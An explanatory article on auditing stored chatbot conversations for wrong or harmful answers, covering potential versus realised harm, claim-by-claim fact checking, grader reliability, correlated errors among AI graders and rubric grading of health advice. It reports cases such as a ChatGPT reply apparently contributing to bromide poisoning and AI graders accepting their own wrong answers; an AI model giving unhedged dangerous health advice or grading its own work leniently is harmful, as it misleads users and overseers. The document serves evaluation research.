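# Judging from transcripts whether AI answers were wrong or harmful

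## What a transcript shows and what it leaves out

The companies that run AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude store many of the chatbots' conversations with users. A transcript is the stored text of one conversation, together with the results of any web search or other tool the AI system used. An audit is a systematic review of a sample of transcripts to measure how often something goes wrong, such as the system stating a falsehood or giving dangerous medical advice.

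A handful of companies hold most of the data, so much of the auditing happens inside them. Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). About 0.51% of conversations concerned elections or voting, in about 0.01% people asked Claude whom or what to vote for, and about 0.002% contained requests that broke Anthropic's election rules. The data show what people typed, but not how they later voted or whether a wrong polling date kept anyone at home.

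Researchers outside AI companies have mostly had to rely on either public collections of chats, which lean towards casual use, or whatever analyses the companies publish. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a third option, which the company tried in spring 2026. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, each used roughly 250,000 conversations to study questions of their own.

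OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day bring health questions to ChatGPT, which produces far too many transcripts for people to read. Auditors therefore use a grader, an AI model instructed to label or score each transcript. They tend to reserve human raters, people who do the same work, for checking the grader on a small subset.

Privacy is another reason to have software read the transcripts. Anthropic's tool Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights, lets staff study traffic without opening individual chats. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio*, a model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done, while leaving out private details. The software groups similar answers and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. A model then writes a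 title and summary for each remaining group, and a final check removes summaries that still contain private information. Analysts see only the summaries and the counts. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA*, using a local copy of the system, that an attacker who plants chats can extract private medical details from the summaries.

A grade is useful only to the extent that it matches the ground truth, the facts against which someone could check it. Researchers can easily create ground truth for the topic of a conversation. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics, and Clio sorted 94% of them into the right category. That figure does not measure how well Clio judges the quality of answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the original tests covered only topics,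 not questions that ask Claude to judge how a model behaved. It also warns that a grader told to find a fault in every conversation will find one. For instance, the grader may label a correct answer "overconfidence" because it contains no hedging.

### Four questions about one answer

Take an invented case. A woman writes that her calf has been sore since a long flight two days ago. The chatbot replies that she has pulled a muscle and should rest. Anyone who wants to know whether this answer did harm has to settle four separate questions:

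1. Was the answer wrong?
2. Did she act on it?
3. Did damage follow?
4. Would the damage have happened anyway?

The answer could be wrong in two senses. A competent grader can see from the text that the reply failed to mention a blood clot, a known danger after long flights, and can mark it down for that. But the transcript doesn't include the ultrasound scan needed to tell whether the patient actually had a clot, so the reply could be careless and still be correct by luck.

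For her, acting on the answer means staying at home and not seeing a doctor, which leaves little trace. She may never write again, and the transcript would then look the same as if she had gone straight to a hospital.

The outcome is what happened to her afterwards. If the clot travelled to her lungs, it injured her. But she might have stayed at home even if she hadn't asked the chatbot, because she disliked doctors or because a friend had told her the same thing. In that case the chatbot's answer was still bad, but the clot would have injured her anyway.

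These questions lead to a distinction between potential and realised harm. Potential harm is the damage an answer could do if someone acted on it, judged from the text. A grader can rate the potential harm of the answer about the sore calf without knowing more about the woman, because a missed clot can kill. Realised harm is damage that did happen and would not have happened without the answer. To establish it, the grader would have to know whether she followed the answer and what happened to her, and roughly estimate what she would have done otherwise. A chat often doesn't show what users did, so Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, rated Claude conversations mainly for their potential to disempower users.

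Even potential harm depends on facts that users leave out. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) describes an experiment in which evaluators scored identical answers for safety on a seven-point scale. For highly vulnerable users, evaluators who knew nothing about the person scored the answers at 5 (safe), while those who knew the person's circumstances scored them at 3 (somewhat unsafe). Adding the details that users said they would disclose to the prompts did not fully close the gap, nor did adding the details that professionals considered relevant to safety.

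Giving an AI grader the missing facts may not solve this problem either. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as judges of safety. The models could learn from new information, but they were generally unlikely to revise a verdict when the context contradicted their initial view.

Even a doctor who has examined the patient may not be able to tell what would have happened anyway. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) discuss reports of psychosis that emerged in people using chatbots. They write that it remains unclear to what extent such cases are new illness or existing illness getting worse. A transcript full of delusional talk could come from either kind of case.

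### From a wrong answer to expected harm

The four questions combine into a rough formula for the harm to expect from one answer:

Expected harm = P(wrong) × P(acted on, given wrong) × P(damage, given acted on) × size of damage − harm expected without the answer

P stands for probability. Each probability covers only the cases that met the previous condition, so P(damage, given acted on) is the chance of damage among people who received a wrong answer and followed it. The size of the damage must be measured in a common unit, such as days of illness or money lost. The amount subtracted must cover the same people and the same kind of damage. The total can be negative, because a mediocre answer may keep someone from getting a worse one elsewhere.

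An example with invented numbers shows how much estimates of harm depend on factors an auditor cannot see. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000,000 health answers, each to a different person, and a perfect grader finds that 2% are seriously wrong. Nobody knows how many people follow the wrong answers or how many of those people are harmed, so the table uses a low and a high guess for each.

| Step | Low guess | High guess |
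|---|---|---|
| Health answers | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Seriously wrong (2%) | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Acted on (20% or 75%) | 4,000 | 15,000 |
| Damage follows (0.1% or 10%) | 4 | 1,500 |

The number of people harmed is somewhere between 4 and 1,500, a 375-fold range. Uncertainty about follow-through contributes a factor of 3.75, and uncertainty about damage contributes a factor of 100. A better grader would not narrow the range, because the example already treats the 2% as exact. Grading transcripts determines only the first factor in the formula.

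The figure of 1,500 still needs adjusting before it is a count of realised harm. If four in ten of those people would have suffered the same damage without the chatbot, for example because a web search would have misled them in the same way, the figure drops to 900. A three-day rash and a stroke also count as one case each until someone rates their severity.

The formula also matters when an audit compares two versions of a chatbot, as audits often do. Suppose a new version halves the rate of serious errors, from 2% to 1%, but writes so persuasively that the share of its wrong answers that people act on rises from 20% to 75%. The number of wrong answers acted on would then rise from 4,000 to 7,500, even though an audit of transcripts would show a clear improvement. A falling error rate is good evidence of falling harm only if the other factors stay roughly constant, and the audit has not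 measured them.

By OpenAI's figures, ChatGPT gives a million health answers about every 36 minutes, counting one answer per person.

### Wrong without harm, and harm without a wrong answer

Under the low guess in the table, nobody acts on 16,000 of the 20,000 seriously wrong answers, so those answers cause no harm. The user might notice the mistake, ask a pharmacist, or have been merely curious. An auditor who reported 20,000 harmed people would greatly overstate the harm, even though every grade was correct.

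People can also be harmed by a correct answer if they misread it or apply it to a situation it was never meant for, and this is easier to overlook. The formula above leaves these cases out because it starts with the probability that the answer was wrong. A full account would need a second product that starts with the probability that the answer was right. There may be many such cases. In the same invented example, 980,000 answers are not seriously wrong. If one in 10,000 of them led to harm through misuse, 98 people would be hurt, and a grader looking for errors would have flagged none of their conversations.

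A real case of poisoning may belong to this group, though the doctors knew the outcome and could not see the conversation, which is the reverse of an auditor's position. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025, *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department saying that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating, and the hospital placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold after he tried to escape. His blood tests appeared to show too much chloride, a false reading that bromide, a chemically similar substance, can cause. A dedicated test found bromide at 1,700 milligrams per litre, where the normal range is 0.9 to 7.3. He recovered over a three-week stay.

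As he improved, he explained that he had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and had decided to remove chloride from his diet as a personal experiment. For three months he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide bought on the internet. He did this after consulting ChatGPT, where he had read that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning", in the case report's words.

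The man was clearly harmed, and by his own account he acted on what he had read. But nobody can establish whether the answer was wrong. The case report leaves it unclear whether the remark about cleaning was in ChatGPT's reply or was added later as an explanation. If it was in the reply, the man may have taken a passable answer about cleaning products and applied it to his food. If the reply presented bromide as a substitute in food, it was dangerously wrong. The doctors had no access to the chat log and could only infer from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0.

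The doctors tried to reconstruct the exchange by asking ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride. The reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's story plausible, but it doesn't show what ChatGPT told him because, as the doctors point out, replies differ between conversations and build on what the user has already typed.

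It is also uncertain what he would have done without ChatGPT. He had decided to give up chloride and was looking for a way to do it, so he might have tried something risky anyway. But the doctors thought it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have mentioned sodium bromide to a patient who wanted a salt substitute. The chatbot probably contributed, but it is impossible to tell how much from one case with no log.

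An auditor who sampled this conversation would have had the opposite problem, because the transcript would not have shown the hospital admission some three months later. The text could well have looked like a brief chemistry question with an acceptable chemistry answer.

Clinical trials of chatbots could in principle provide both conversations and participants' outcomes, since researchers know the participants and can follow them up, but the trials have seldom used the conversations. According to the survey of earlier work in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), the first trials, such as one of the mental-health chatbot Woebot, reported outcomes and how much people used the product. The first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI measured changes in symptoms, and its staff monitored the conversations for safety but did not analyse them systematically. The closest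 precedent the survey found for combining the two kinds of evidence is a randomised study of chatbot use in which researchers classified behaviour across 300,000 messages and related it to the participants' loneliness and dependence.

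## Checking factual claims without an answer key

Checking facts is easy when the right answer is already written down. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a grader that had the correct answers agreed with a human annotator on 98% of replies to factual questions with a single answer, and on 99.3% of replies to questions with several. In real conversations, people ask about things like their own tenancy agreement or a film they half remember. There is no answer key for these questions, so the grader has to find the facts itself.

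### Splitting an answer into claims

A long answer is rarely all right or all wrong, so auditors check it claim by claim. The method goes back to FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023 to score biographies written by language models, and to SAFE, a 2024 system from Google DeepMind that looks up each claim with web searches. A typical audit follows these steps:

1. Split the answer into separate factual claims and reword each so that it makes sense alone.
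2. Drop opinions, encouragement and anything irrelevant to the question.
3. Search for evidence on each remaining claim.
4. Mark each claim true, false or unsure, and rate each false one as a major or minor error.
5. Over the whole sample, report the share of claims that are false and the share of answers with at least one major error.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to take paracetamol for a headache, and part of the answer calls paracetamol "a sensible first choice". The grader drops that remark because it is an opinion, which leaves ten claims to check.

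| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug | True |
| It lowers fever as well as easing pain | True |
| Adults can take one or two 500 mg tablets at a time | True |
| They should wait at least four hours between doses | True |
| The limit for an adult is eight grams a day | False, major (the limit is four grams) |
| An overdose can damage the liver | True |
| Many cold and flu remedies also contain it | True |
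| It first went on sale in Britain in 1946 | False, minor (it was 1956) |
| Breastfeeding mothers can take it | True |
| It fails to help one headache in six | Unsure |

Two of the ten claims are false, so the error rate is 20%. The rate becomes 22% if the auditor leaves out the unsure claim and 30% if the auditor counts it as false, so the auditor has to state how they treated unsure claims. The answer also counts as having a major error, and would even if the other nine claims were true.

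Auditors need both the share of claims that are false and the share of answers with a major error, because the same share of false claims can affect many users or few. If 100 answers make ten claims each and 50 of those 1,000 claims are major errors, the share of false claims is 5%. Half the users received a seriously wrong answer if each error is in a different answer, but only 5% did if all the errors are in five answers. A chatbot can also lower its share of false claims by adding true trivia to its answers, without removing any errors.

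This procedure misses some bad answers. The chatbot that told the woman with the sore calf to rest never mentioned blood clots, and a grader can't mark an omission as a false claim. The chatbot did claim that she had pulled a muscle, but no web search can show whether she had. Claim-by-claim checking works best on general statements that someone has published evidence about.

### OpenAI's measurements on ChatGPT conversations

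OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the GPT-5 models, applies this kind of check to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The models could browse the web while answering. A grader that also had web access extracted the claims from each answer and looked for major and minor errors. OpenAI compared two new models with the ones they replaced: gpt-5-main, a fast model, with GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, with o3. The results OpenAI published were:

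| Model | False claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

Both new models did better than their predecessors on both error measures. However, the last column shows that gpt-5-main also made fewer correct claims per answer than GPT-4o. If every claim counted as either correct or false, GPT-4o made about 1.0 false claims per answer and gpt-5-main about 0.6, and part of that drop came from gpt-5-main making fewer claims overall.

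The two figures for gpt-5-thinking are similar but count different things. By the same rough arithmetic, 100 of its answers contain about 34 false claims, but only about five of those answers contain a major error. So most of its false claims must have been minor, unless the major ones were concentrated in a few answers.

OpenAI describes the grading in more detail for a second test, which used public sets of questions, including those from FActScore. One copy of o3 listed the factual claims in each answer. Other copies checked the claims in batches of ten with a browsing tool and marked each one true, false or unsure. In this test gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. Because o3 was also grading its own answers, any leniency towards them would have made the gap look smaller.

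To check how far the grader could be trusted, OpenAI had people independently assess claims that the grader had extracted from the ChatGPT answers. They agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI manually inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to identify more errors correctly than the people did, and took this as a reason to trust it.

That may well be true, since a model that can run a search for every claim has an advantage over a tired person working through a queue. But OpenAI, which built both the models and the grader, apparently settled the disagreements itself. The system card doesn't state who inspected the disagreements, how many claims they covered, or whether the inspectors knew which verdict was the grader's.

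The 75% agreement is also hard to reconcile with the low error rates. Suppose people and the grader each gave a true-or-false verdict on an ordinary sample of 100 claims, and the grader marked 13 false, roughly the highest rate in the table. They would have disagreed on 25 claims. The grader's 13 flags could account for at most 13 of those disagreements, so people must have called at least 12 claims false that the grader had passed. Either people objected to many claims that the grader accepted, or the sample had more doubtful claims than normal traffic, or the verdicts had more options than true and false. Breaking down the disagreements by who called the claim false would show which.

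*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, breaks down how its grader and human raters judged GPT-4o's answers. They agreed on 88.3% of them. The grader rejected 10.8% of answers that the humans accepted, often because the answer was correct but vague, and accepted only 0.9% that the humans rejected. The grader marked 37.9% of the answers wrong, compared with 28.0% for the humans, so it was too strict by 9.9 percentage points. The human raters were two of the study's authors, but they worked separately, had the official answers, and agreed closely with each other.

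To confirm OpenAI's reading independently, outside experts would need to judge the disputed claims with sources at hand and without knowing who gave which verdict. They would also need to check a random sample of the claims where people and the grader agreed, because both could be wrong. And they would need to read some answers whole, because reviewers who assess only the claims the grader extracted can't notice false statements it skipped. An auditor could then use the results to correct the published rates for the grader's mistakes.

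Until then, the comparisons between models are more trustworthy than the individual rates. A grader that misjudged all four models in the same way could easily turn a true 8% into 4.8%, but would be unlikely to produce a fall from 22.0% to 4.8% if the models did not actually differ.

### Conversations that users had flagged

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a factuality test based on ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier OpenAI models had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI removed identifying details from the conversations, then measured how often a model made any error and how often it repeated the error the user had flagged. For the second measure, the user's flag provides something close to an answer key, although users can be mistaken.

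Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged errors. OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially prone to error and that the rates should not be read as production rates. Comparing them with the 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking therefore would not show whether ChatGPT has become more or less accurate.

Flagged conversations also miss errors that users believe, which matter for studying harm because people act on them. If a chatbot gives someone the wrong maximum dose and the person doesn't notice the error, they won't flag the conversation, so it never enters the set.

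Selecting old models' failures also makes the test harder for those models, so a newer model would look better on it even if it were no more accurate overall. In the same document, OpenAI says it expected older models to do worse on its tests of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, because the prompts had been built to defeat those models. How much this affects the factuality result depends on how many of the flagged answers came from GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

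### When the grader doesn't know the answer

The search in step 3 matters because a grader without evidence relies on what it already knows. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much grading suffers when the grader doesn't know enough. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. GPT-4 had written that benchmark's reference answers, and the researchers corrected 15 of the 40 that were wrong or badly reasoned. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct, incorrect or not sure. The researchers set aside the 14% on which the annotators had no clear verdict.

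Five of the models then acted as graders. For each one, the researchers separated the questions it had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. They measured agreement with the human experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The results for GPT-4o as the grader were:

| Reference the grader received | Choosing the better of two answers: questions it got right | Choosing: questions it got wrong | Marking one answer: questions it got right | Marking: questions it got wrong |
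|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

An audit of transcripts usually resembles the setting in the two right-hand columns, because each conversation contains only one answer, with no other to compare it to. In that setting, when GPT-4o judged answers to questions it couldn't answer itself, its verdicts without a reference were only slightly better than chance. Giving it an expert's answer made up most of the shortfall. Even Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, judged better with an expert's answer than GPT-4o did without one.

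This failure is a problem for auditors because the grader and the chatbot are likely to get the same questions wrong, particularly when a company uses one of its models to grade another. The grader is then least reliable on the questions where the chatbot makes errors. The graders in the experiment also tended to accept their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer graders can answer many more questions, so these numbers probably overstate how often a current grader fails. But they give no reason to think it would do better on the questions it still can't answer. A web search helps if it finds the right answer, but incorrect evidence can make a grader worse. When Krumdick and colleagues supplied references with deliberate mistakes, average agreement fell from 0.46 with no reference to 0.21 on the questions GPT-4o could answer. With references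 that GPT-4o wrote and people verified, agreement was 0.61, not far below the 0.69 for references written by experts. An auditor could therefore save labour by having experts check model-written answers instead of writing their own.

### When the grader overrules its evidence

A grader can find the right page and still judge by what it learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Judging Against the Reference*. They took questions from four public datasets, replaced the correct reference answers with wrong ones, and told 13 models to grade answers purely by whether they matched the reference supplied. Half the answers matched, so guessing would score 50%.

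GPT-4o graded 98.5% of answers to SciQ science questions correctly when it had the original references. Replacing each reference with an answer from another question cut its accuracy to 49.8%, while a more plausible wrong reference cut it to 77.1%. Graders typically erred by rejecting answers that matched the reference but contradicted their own answer to the question. When the researchers used a grader's own answer as the replacement reference, accuracy barely dropped, which suggests that the graders could follow the instructions well enough.

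GPT-5 lost less than three percentage points on every dataset. Reasoning before the verdict seems to help. On the science questions, one Qwen model fell to 49.3%, while the version that reasons first fell only to 85.2%. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning, giving examples and writing more detailed instructions did not solve the problem.

The danger for an audit is facts that have changed since the grader was trained. If a health agency has lowered a recommended dose, a grader that relies on its memory rather than on the agency's new page will mark an up-to-date answer wrong and an outdated one right.

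In this experiment, Lee and colleagues measured whether graders obey the reference, which is only part of what an auditor needs to know. All the swapped references were false, so a grader that ignored them disobeyed its instructions but got the facts right. Some web pages are also false, so an auditor needs a grader that rejects bad pages and accepts corrections from good ones.

### What the grader has to see

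Many chatbot answers rely on outside material, such as a web page the system retrieved or a document the user uploaded. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked what it typically costs to add a storey to a house. The chatbot retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to answer. A grader given only this reply found no error in any of three runs. With the passages as well, the grader flagged that the first one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

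The three authors, who work at the AI company Hosho, ran the same comparison on seven public benchmarks, changing only what the grader saw. They scored each grader by averaging the share of faulty items it flagged and the share of sound items it left alone, so random guessing would score about 0.5. On one benchmark of factual claims, three graders scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive grader cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but without the source it scored lower than the cheapest did with it.

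A grader shown only the most relevant 11% of a source found 98% of the errors it found with the whole text. A plausible but unrelated document of the same length raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Kumar and colleagues committed to detailed numerical predictions before running the experiments, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the standard for success. Their broader theory of grading therefore deserves caution, but the large gain from seeing the source doesn't depend on it.

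What a company keeps in its transcripts limits what anyone can audit later. A transcript that includes the pages the chatbot read lets a grader see whether the chatbot misreported them. If the company deletes an uploaded contract to protect the user's privacy, a grader can no longer tell whether the summary of it was accurate.

A grader who can see the source can tell whether it supports the answer, which is easier than judging whether the answer is correct. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a university chatbot that answers questions about postponing exams. Three people and GPT-5.4 scored its replies to 43 questions on a scale from 0 to 2, and GPT-5.4 saw the policy text the chatbot had retrieved. GPT-5.4's average score was within 0.04 points of the humans' for whether that text supported the reply, but 0.2 points higher for whether the reply was correct.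 The people also found correctness harder to judge. All three gave the same score on 56% of replies, compared with 90% for support. The sample is small, but the difference makes sense because a reply can follow a policy document faithfully and still be wrong if it leaves out a condition or the document is out of date.

### Asking again

Some checks try to do without any source. One is to put the same question to the chatbot several times and see whether its answers vary. Farquhar and colleagues developed a well-known version in 2024 called semantic entropy. Software groups the sampled answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "it's Paris" count as one answer, and then measures how widely the answers are spread:

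Entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of samples in each group, and Σ is the sum over the groups. Suppose the auditor asks a chatbot ten times what year paracetamol went on sale in Britain. If all ten answers are the same, the entropy is 0. If five answers are 1956, three are 1946 and two are 1950, the entropy is about 1.5 bits, and the auditor has reason to suspect the chatbot is guessing.

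The method can detect guesses but not mistakes the model has learned. A chatbot that has learned the wrong year will repeat it in all ten answers, giving an entropy of 0. The auditor also needs access to the version of the chatbot that had the conversation, because the method compares several answers and a stored transcript contains only one.

Repeating the grading has similar limits. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes a test of 12 graders that rated single answers without a reference. Their ratings changed from one run to the next and clustered near the top of the scale, because most answers look good when read alone. Averaging several runs would reduce the variation, but the ratings would still be too high. A grader that gives the same verdict every time can also be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier work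 in which two small graders were highly repeatable but agreed only weakly with a panel of people.

### When several graders agree

Auditors can also ask several models and trust a verdict when the models agree. This works to the extent that the models make mistakes on different claims. Suppose two models each judge whether claims are true or false, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of claims. If half of each model's errors coincide with the other's, both are wrong on 5%.

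| | Independent errors | Half the errors coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85% |
| They disagree | 18% | 10% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5% |
| Wrong verdicts among those they agree on | 1.2% | 5.6% |

The graders that share errors agree in 90% of cases, compared with 82% for those that don't. An auditor who took agreement as a sign of quality would prefer the graders that share errors, even though their agreed verdicts are wrong more than four times as often.

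Measurements on real models look more like the right-hand column, or worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

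The same team then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others, much as a grader without a reference does. The grader marked a weaker model's wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake itself. Each grader therefore overstated the accuracy of weaker models, often most for those from its own company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked them wrong when they correctly answered questions it had got wrong. This undermines the assumption that a grader's mistakes cancel out when an audit compares an old chatbot with a new one.

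*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer graders on picking the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right on 91–93% of 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means independent and 1 means they always err together. The correlation is only 0.44 in the invented example above, where half the errors coincide. The three models erred together 7.7 times as often as independent graders would. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, their average accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

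Wrong labels in the benchmark may explain some of this. If a label is wrong, every good grader will seem to make the same error on it, and bad labels could account for a larger share of apparent errors as graders become more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that hard questions mostly did not explain the pattern, but their experiment doesn't identify the cause.

A standard formula converts the correlation into a number of independent votes:

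Effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of graders and r is the average correlation between their errors. Three graders with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent graders of the same quality would have been right almost always. Answers to this task were harder to score than most factual claims, because the correct label was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people often disagree about such sentences.

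Models also make the same mistakes in fields where wrong answers could hurt someone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested graders on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. The study took 92 items that one grader had judged incorrectly and gave them to three others. Those graders repeated the error in 55.8% of their verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected if graders made errors independently.

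Choosing less similar graders helps somewhat. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.07) between the errors of leading models and those of small downloadable models. Adding five of the small models to six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were wrong much more often. The mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, slightly below the 93.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached without the small models.

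Disagreement between graders is still an easy way to find claims that a person should check, but it can't be the only way. In Kohli's test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and on some of those they all gave the same wrong label. An auditor who sent people only the disputed items would miss these shared errors, so human raters also have to check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts.

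## Grading open-ended advice against expert criteria

Claim-by-claim checking can't catch omissions, so it is a poor way to grade advice. Someone who asks how to reply to a landlord, or what to do about a friend who has stopped eating, could receive good replies that have little in common. There is no single right answer to compare them to, so auditors ask professionals to write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for what a good reply should contain and what it must avoid. A grader then checks the reply against each criterion.

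### From criteria to a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known rubric-based test of health advice. It consists of 5,000 conversations between a chatbot and a patient or health professional, with 48,562 criteria in all, according to National Law Review's *HealthBench*. That is roughly ten criteria per conversation. OpenAI built it with 262 doctors who have practised in 60 countries, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports. The scoring works as follows:

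1. Doctors write criteria for the reply to the last message in a conversation. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not do.
2. The chatbot writes its reply.
3. A grader, GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each criterion.
4. Software adds up the points and divides them by the most the reply could have earned.

Score = points earned ÷ total of the positive points

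The grader's instructions are narrow. For example, the prompt in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tells the grader to judge strictly by how well the reply fits the criterion and not to evaluate the reply in general. This stops the grader from applying its own standards, but it also lets a reply contain dangerous advice without losing points if no doctor wrote a criterion against it.

Writing criteria takes a lot of doctors' time. For *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on Chinese online consultations, a model drafted the criteria from the case and the original reply from the patient's doctor. Doctors then sent back corrections in repeated rounds until they had no more. *MedRealMM* did not treat the original reply as the right answer, so a chatbot could earn points for something the first doctor had overlooked.

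### The same reply to two people

Suppose two people send a chatbot the same message, saying that their chest has been sore since they moved some boxes yesterday and asking if they have pulled a muscle. One is a healthy 24-year-old woman. The other is a 61-year-old man who had a heart attack two years ago but doesn't mention it because he is thinking about the boxes. The chatbot tells both that they probably strained a muscle and should rest for a few days. This is sound advice for the woman, but the man may be having another heart attack and could die if he follows it.

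The two transcripts are identical, so a grader has no basis for scoring them differently. A doctor writing a rubric for this message might choose the invented criteria below. The short reply is the one above. The careful reply says that lifting can strain a chest muscle, asks about heart disease and other symptoms, and tells the user to call an ambulance if the pain spreads to an arm or the jaw or comes with sweating or breathlessness.

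| Criterion | Points | Short reply | Careful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that lifting can strain a chest muscle | +4 | 4 | 4 |
| Asks about heart disease or other symptoms | +8 | 0 | 8 |
| Names the symptoms that need an ambulance | +10 | 0 | 10 |
| Advises rest without mentioning the heart | −9 | −9 | 0 |
| Total, out of 22 | | −5 (−23%) | 22 (100%) |

The rubric can give credit for the question and the warning because both are in the text and are good practice with any user. But it can't show whether the advice fitted the person. The short reply scores −23% even though it fitted the woman. That score is fair for a careless reply, but an auditor would be mistaken to count it as wrong advice for her.

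The full score also doesn't show that the careful reply served the man well. If his pain stays in his chest and he isn't sweating, he may take the list of symptoms to mean that he can stay at home. The chatbot can correct this if he answers its question about heart disease, but if he closes the app instead, the transcript ends there and the reply still gets a full score.

The weights also depend on how bad a doctor thinks it would be for someone like the woman to spend an evening in an emergency department unnecessarily. A doctor who worried more about needless visits would give fewer points for the ambulance warning. Because the weights reflect only how much each item matters to the quality of a reply, estimating possible damage requires a separate severity scale.

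Adding up points can also hide a serious omission. If the rubric had another 30 points for clear and friendly explanation, a reply that met every criterion except the ambulance warning would score 81%. Some tests avoid this by giving credit only when every requirement is met. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes one such test, PhysicianBench, in which AI systems work through 100 cases in simulated patient records and succeed on a case only if they pass all its checkpoints.

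### How closely graders and doctors agree

To check the grader, OpenAI also had doctors decide whether replies met the criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 doctors. The verdicts covered 29,511 cases, each a single reply judged by a single criterion. Exactly two doctors judged 94.1% of the cases, and doctors disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

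Much of the doctors' agreement on 77.5% of cases could be due to chance. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two doctors marking at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Correcting for chance gives a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.4.

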